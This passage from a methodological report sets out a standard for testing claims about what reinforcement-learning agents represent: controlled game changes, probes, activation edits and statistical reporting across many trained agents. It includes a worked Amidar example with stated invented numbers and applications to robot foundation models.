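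This standard takes the principle of severity from Mayo, the benchmark agents from Witty and colleagues, the random-label control from Hewitt and Liang, and the sequence from decoding to steering from Bhardwaj and colleagues. This report combines these into four levels and adds the refuting results and the order of the steps below. None of these researchers has proposed the resulting standard.

### The procedure

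1. Write the claim in a form that can fail, for which Atrey and colleagues provide a template. The claim should also state the range of changes it covers, and whether it is about one trained network or all the networks that a training method produces.
2. Name the rivals. Anything that varied together with the variable during training is a candidate, such as elapsed time, the displayed score or the position of another object.
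3. Choose changes for which the claim and its rivals predict different actions. Witty and colleagues distinguish between adding or removing an object and giving an existing object a new value, such as a new position. They advise matching the type and size of the changes to the variation expected where the agent will be used.
4. Fix the thresholds for success and failure before seeing the results.
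5. Run the behavioural tests, with random play and a benchmark agent for reference. They are usually the cheapest tests, and they can sometimes refute a claim of use before anyone looks inside the network.
6. Probe the activations in both ordinary and changed games.
7. Edit the activations and check whether the agent's actions change as the claim predicts.

In the third step, everything except the chosen variable should stay the same. *Encoded but Not in Control* does this strictly with robot policies. The researchers recorded a successful run and, at every point where the policy planned its next movements, calculated what it would have planned under a different instruction. The images, the robot's state and the random noise were identical each time. The robot never carried out the alternative plans, so they could not affect later images or robot states.

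The fourth step guards against probing many variables in many layers and reporting only the best result. This resembles Mayo's example of a Texan who fires at the side of a barn, then paints targets around the clusters of bullet holes. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, applying it to 20 irrelevant variables gives a 64% chance of at least one.

*Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024) argues that publishing the thresholds in advance doesn't help readers judge a test's severity when researchers may deviate from their plans. Mayo accepts that a hypothesis stated in advance can still be biased, and that the data that suggested a claim can sometimes test it severely. As a further safeguard, researchers who study game-playing agents can generate new levels, train new agents and repeat the test.

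Claims about world models need a more specific behavioural test. *Learning Explicit Behavioral Models with Adaptive Questions and World-Model Probes* (Shindo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which a program saves the state of an Atari-style game, chooses a few moves, and runs them both in the real game and in the agent's model of it. The program then compares the predicted events, rewards and movements with the real ones. Shindo and colleagues consider this stricter than checking the model against recorded games, because a model can fit data it has already seen and still be wrong. Their agents consist of readable rules, whereas an experimenter testing a neural network would first have to decode its predictions.

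Shindo and colleagues also judge each measure separately instead of combining them into one score. By default, they accept a change to an agent only if it improves at least one measure by a set amount and no other measure falls by more than a set tolerance. A standard for representations needs a similar rule, so that an excellent probe score can't make up for a failed intervention.

### How many agents to train, and what to report

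A claim about what DQN learns requires many agents, each trained separately from different random starting weights. A thousand games played by one trained network are evidence about only that network. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares a training algorithm to a breed of rat and each trained agent to an individual rat. Close study of one agent, as in the Sokoban experiments, can support a claim about that agent.

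Patterson and colleagues say that five runs are almost always too few for a strong claim, and that even 30 can be too few. In one of their examples, about 5% of DQN agents do very badly at a small benchmark task. The chance that a sample of n agents includes none of these is

0.95ⁿ,

which is about 60% for 10 agents and 21% for 30. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, a researcher would need 59.

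A similar calculation shows how little a perfect record proves. If all n agents pass a test, the 95% upper limit on the share of agents that would fail it is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is 45% for 5 agents, 26% for 10 and 9.5% for 30. Ten agents may therefore be enough to show that a training method usually produces a certain representation, but not that it nearly always does.

The interval a study reports should match its claim. A confidence interval shows how precisely the study has estimated an average, and it shrinks as the number of runs grows. With 3 runs, the usual 95% interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations on each side of the average, and with 10 runs about 0.7. A tolerance interval estimates the range that contains a given share of agents, such as 90%, so it doesn't shrink to zero as runs are added. Patterson and colleagues recommend it when the behaviour of individual agents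 matters. It usually does for claims about what agents learn, because an average can hide a few agents that learned something different.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends using a stratified bootstrap to calculate confidence intervals for results across many games. This method repeatedly resamples the runs of each game, with replacement, and recalculates the overall score each time. The spread of these scores gives the interval. On a set of 26 Atari games, this worked well with as few as 10 runs per game. The paper also recommends publishing every run, plotting the share of runs above each score, and avoiding tests that only label a result significant or not.

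They prefer to summarize results with the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the runs. It is much more stable than the median, which would require about 50 to 100 runs in these games. But dropping the lowest quarter can also remove evidence of failure. Patterson and colleagues found DQN agents that learned to jump off a cliff in every episode of a simple task, and an interquartile mean could leave those agents out. They consider the interquartile mean most useful for combining results from different games, some of which are nearly trivial or nearly impossible.

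More runs do not make an unfair comparison fair. CURL's Atari results came from 20 runs, but Agarwal and colleagues report that its scoring method differed from the one used for DER, the agent it extends. When they scored DER using CURL's method, it did far better than CURL's published results.

Testing the same agents on both the original and changed games also makes a study more sensitive, because the analysis can compare each agent's two scores. If several comparisons bear on one claim, the simplest correction divides the permitted error rate among them, so five comparisons with a total rate of 5% get 1% each.

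### A worked case: filled segments in Amidar

Suppose a researcher claims that DQN agents trained on Amidar represent which segments of the board are filled, and use this to choose their route. The three main alternative explanations of their behaviour are that the agents follow a memorised route, use the displayed score as a clock, or react only to the segments next to the player. The numbers in this example are invented.

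The researcher trains 20 agents and finds 100 junctions in each agent's ordinary games where the agent takes an unfilled branch over a filled one. The main test swaps which branch is filled and leaves the player and enemies where they were. The branches have the same length, so the total filled is unchanged and the displayed score still fits the board. All four frames that the network receives must show the new board, or the agent might react to a sudden flash instead of to the segments.

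The researcher also saves the game at each junction, continues play along both branches, and keeps only the junctions where the newly unfilled branch is the better choice. A benchmark agent trained on boards with varied segments takes that branch 85% of the time, so the test is not too hard for this kind of network.

The rival explanations lead to different results. An agent that has memorised a route, or that relies on the unchanged score, will keep taking the old branch. An agent with local rules may pass, so a second test swaps segments that begin one junction further on. A third test changes only the displayed score. If the claim is true, this change should not affect the route.

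Next, the researcher trains linear probes on boards from other agents' games, where the segments fill in different orders, and tests them on the swapped boards. Finally, the researcher returns to the ordinary boards and, without changing the screen, edits the activations so that the probes' outputs show the two branches as swapped.

The table shows three possible patterns of results, averaged over the 20 agents. Recovery is Allchin's baseline-adjusted measure of probe accuracy.

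| Measurement | Needed for support | Supports | Refutes | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near swap: takes the newly unfilled branch | At least 70% | 81% | 6% | 14% |
| Near swap: takes the old branch | At most 20% | 11% | 90% | 21% |
| Near swap: takes neither | At most 20% | 8% | 4% | 65% |
| Far swap: takes the better branch | At least 70% | 75% | 5% | 12% |
| Only the score changes: keeps its route | At least 90% | 95% | 48% | 91% |
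| Probe recovery on swapped boards (untrained network: 0.60) | At least 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Edited activations: takes the other branch | At least 60% | 72% | 5% | 35% |
| Random edits: takes the other branch | At most 15% | 6% | 5% | 31% |

The first pattern supports the claim. None of the rival explanations accounts for both the near and far swaps, and luck is very unlikely to explain even the near ones. If an agent tossed a coin at each of 100 junctions, the chance of it taking the correct branch at 70 or more would be about 1 in 25,000. The edits show that the information in the activations affects the route, since random edits rarely change it. The results cover rearranged segments on the usual board, but not new track layouts. If 18 of the 20 agents passed individually, the researcher should say so and describe the two that didn't.

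The second pattern refutes the claim, even though the probe works almost as well as in the first. A DQN agent has no memory beyond its four frames, and the two versions of each junction differ only in their segments. An agent that nearly always takes the same branch in both versions is therefore not using the segments to choose a branch. Changing the displayed score alters its route about half the time, so it probably relies on the score.

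In the third pattern, the agent usually stops or wavers when it meets a swapped junction. This change in behaviour shows that the network responds to the segments, but the response doesn't produce sensible play. This refutes the claim that the agent's use of the segments generalises to swapped boards. Whether the agent uses them on ordinary boards is still unclear, because the edits barely did better than random ones and may simply have disrupted the network. Smaller edits, or boards taken from other agents' games, might resolve this.

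In the published Amidar results, the agent mostly stood still on boards with extra filled segments, which is closest to this third pattern. Nobody has published the probes and edits needed to find out what the network represented about the segments.

### Is the standard too strict?

Requiring several tests raises the chance of rejecting a true claim. If a true claim has a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has a 59% chance of passing them all. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* describes a similar criticism of Mayo's approach, that a theory becomes less likely to pass as researchers divide it into more parts and test each separately.

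An argument can be stronger than its weakest step. Mayo describes checking her weight on three scales before and after a trip. All three show a gain of at least four pounds, and all three weigh some books correctly. Each scale could be slightly wrong, but they are unlikely to share an error, so together they provide stronger evidence than any one of them. Board swaps, probes and edits also have different weaknesses, so one borderline result among several clear ones is not necessarily a reason to reject a claim.

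The objection does apply to strong claims, because a claim of dependence requires both good play in changed games and evidence of what causes that good play. But when a strong claim fails, the researcher can still make weaker ones. For example, if an agent fails every test of generality but there is good evidence that it uses a variable in ordinary play, the researcher can still claim that it uses the variable there.

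The tests may also need less computing than ordinary benchmarking. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarks in reinforcement learning, argues that ranking algorithms rigorously takes a great deal of computing, while controlled experiments on how an algorithm works don't need as much. According to Agarwal and colleagues, five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days on one graphics processor. That is roughly four days per run, so the 20 Amidar agents would take about 80 days. The swaps, probes and edits would add little to this.

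A researcher who can train only one agent should limit the claim to that agent. If the researcher can read the agent's activations but not change them, the claim should be only that the variable can be decoded from them.

### When nobody can edit the environment

Many environments have no equivalent of Intervenidar. Some still let an experimenter save and restore a state, and so try different moves from the same point. Others let the agent take over from a person or another agent. HackAtari shows that researchers can sometimes alter a game without its source code, and in a physical environment someone can simply move an object.

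Otherwise, researchers can look for occasions when the variable and its rivals happen not to change together. In Pong, these might be moments when the opponent is far from the ball. Such evidence is weaker because the occasions may differ in other ways. Mayo gives the example of studies that repeatedly found less heart disease among women who took hormone replacement therapy. A large randomised trial then found that the treatment increased the risk. Women who chose the treatment had been healthier to begin with, and repeating the same kind of study could not reveal this.

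Without controlled changes, a researcher should conclude from behaviour only that the agent's actions vary with the variable in the situations observed. If the network is accessible, editing its activations can still support the claim that the agent uses the variable in ordinary play, but not that its representation is general.

### Large models

Researchers can now run these tests on fairly large models. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) reports more than 775,000 interventions on three openly available models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The researchers copied activations from one run into another, using pairs of runs designed so that different explanations predicted different movements.

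For example, suppose the robot is told to pick up the apple, and the copied activations come from a run in which the apple and banana had swapped places and the robot was told to pick up the banana. If the activations specify which object to fetch, the robot should reach for the banana. If they specify a location, it should reach for the apple, because the apple is now where the banana was in the other run.

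The researchers measured how far each change moved the arm's planned path from the original towards the path for the other object:

E = (τ_patch − τ_o) · (τ_ref − τ_o) / ‖τ_ref − τ_o‖².

Here τ_o is the original path, τ_patch is the path after copying, and τ_ref is the path the model plans when told to fetch the other object. E is 0 if copying doesn't move the path toward τ_ref and 1 if it moves the path the full distance. In the model MolmoBot, 36 connections carry information from the part that processes images and text to the part that plans movements. Copying the activations at one of them gave an E of more than 0.5, and copying them at three neighbouring connections gave nearly 0.7.

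The researchers then trained a version of MolmoBot with only those three connections. It succeeded in 46.7% of 3,000 simulated attempts, compared with 46.9% for the original, and needed a third less computation. As a control, they removed all but one connection from the original model and trained it further. It succeeded 44.5% of the time when the remaining connection came from the influential group, but only 17.8% when it came from elsewhere. The finding correctly predicted which connections the model could do without, and that is a fairly severe test. However, the copying experiments covered only the first moment of each task, so they provide less evidence about how the models use the information later.

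Cost is therefore a weaker excuse than it used to be, at least for models of this size. Lack of access is a bigger obstacle, because outsiders usually can't read or edit the activations of a company's private model. They can still claim that the model's behaviour responds correctly to a variable across the changes they tested, but they shouldn't present this as a finding about its internal state.

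### When reliable behaviour is enough

Someone who buys a warehouse robot may not care what it represents if it works. Mayo accepts that a low error rate is what matters for some tasks, such as deciding which of millions of particle collisions to record. Such a buyer doesn't need probes or edits, and the seller doesn't need to mention representations.

*LIBERO-MAX* (2026) is a good model for testing this kind of claim. It runs each robot policy on 8,000 simulated cases, once normally and once with an unexpected event. The researchers chose the cases without regard to how the policies performed. They measured whether each policy still completed its task after the event, but did not assess whether its internal state was accurate.

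A claim of reliability also needs severe tests. Even 300 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 1%, and the rate could be higher if the buyer will use the robot in different conditions. The seller can report the robot's success rate under a stated range of conditions. If the buyer plans to change the lighting, the packaging or the layout beyond that range, the measured rate no longer applies, and the seller has to test the new conditions or provide evidence of what the robot relies on.
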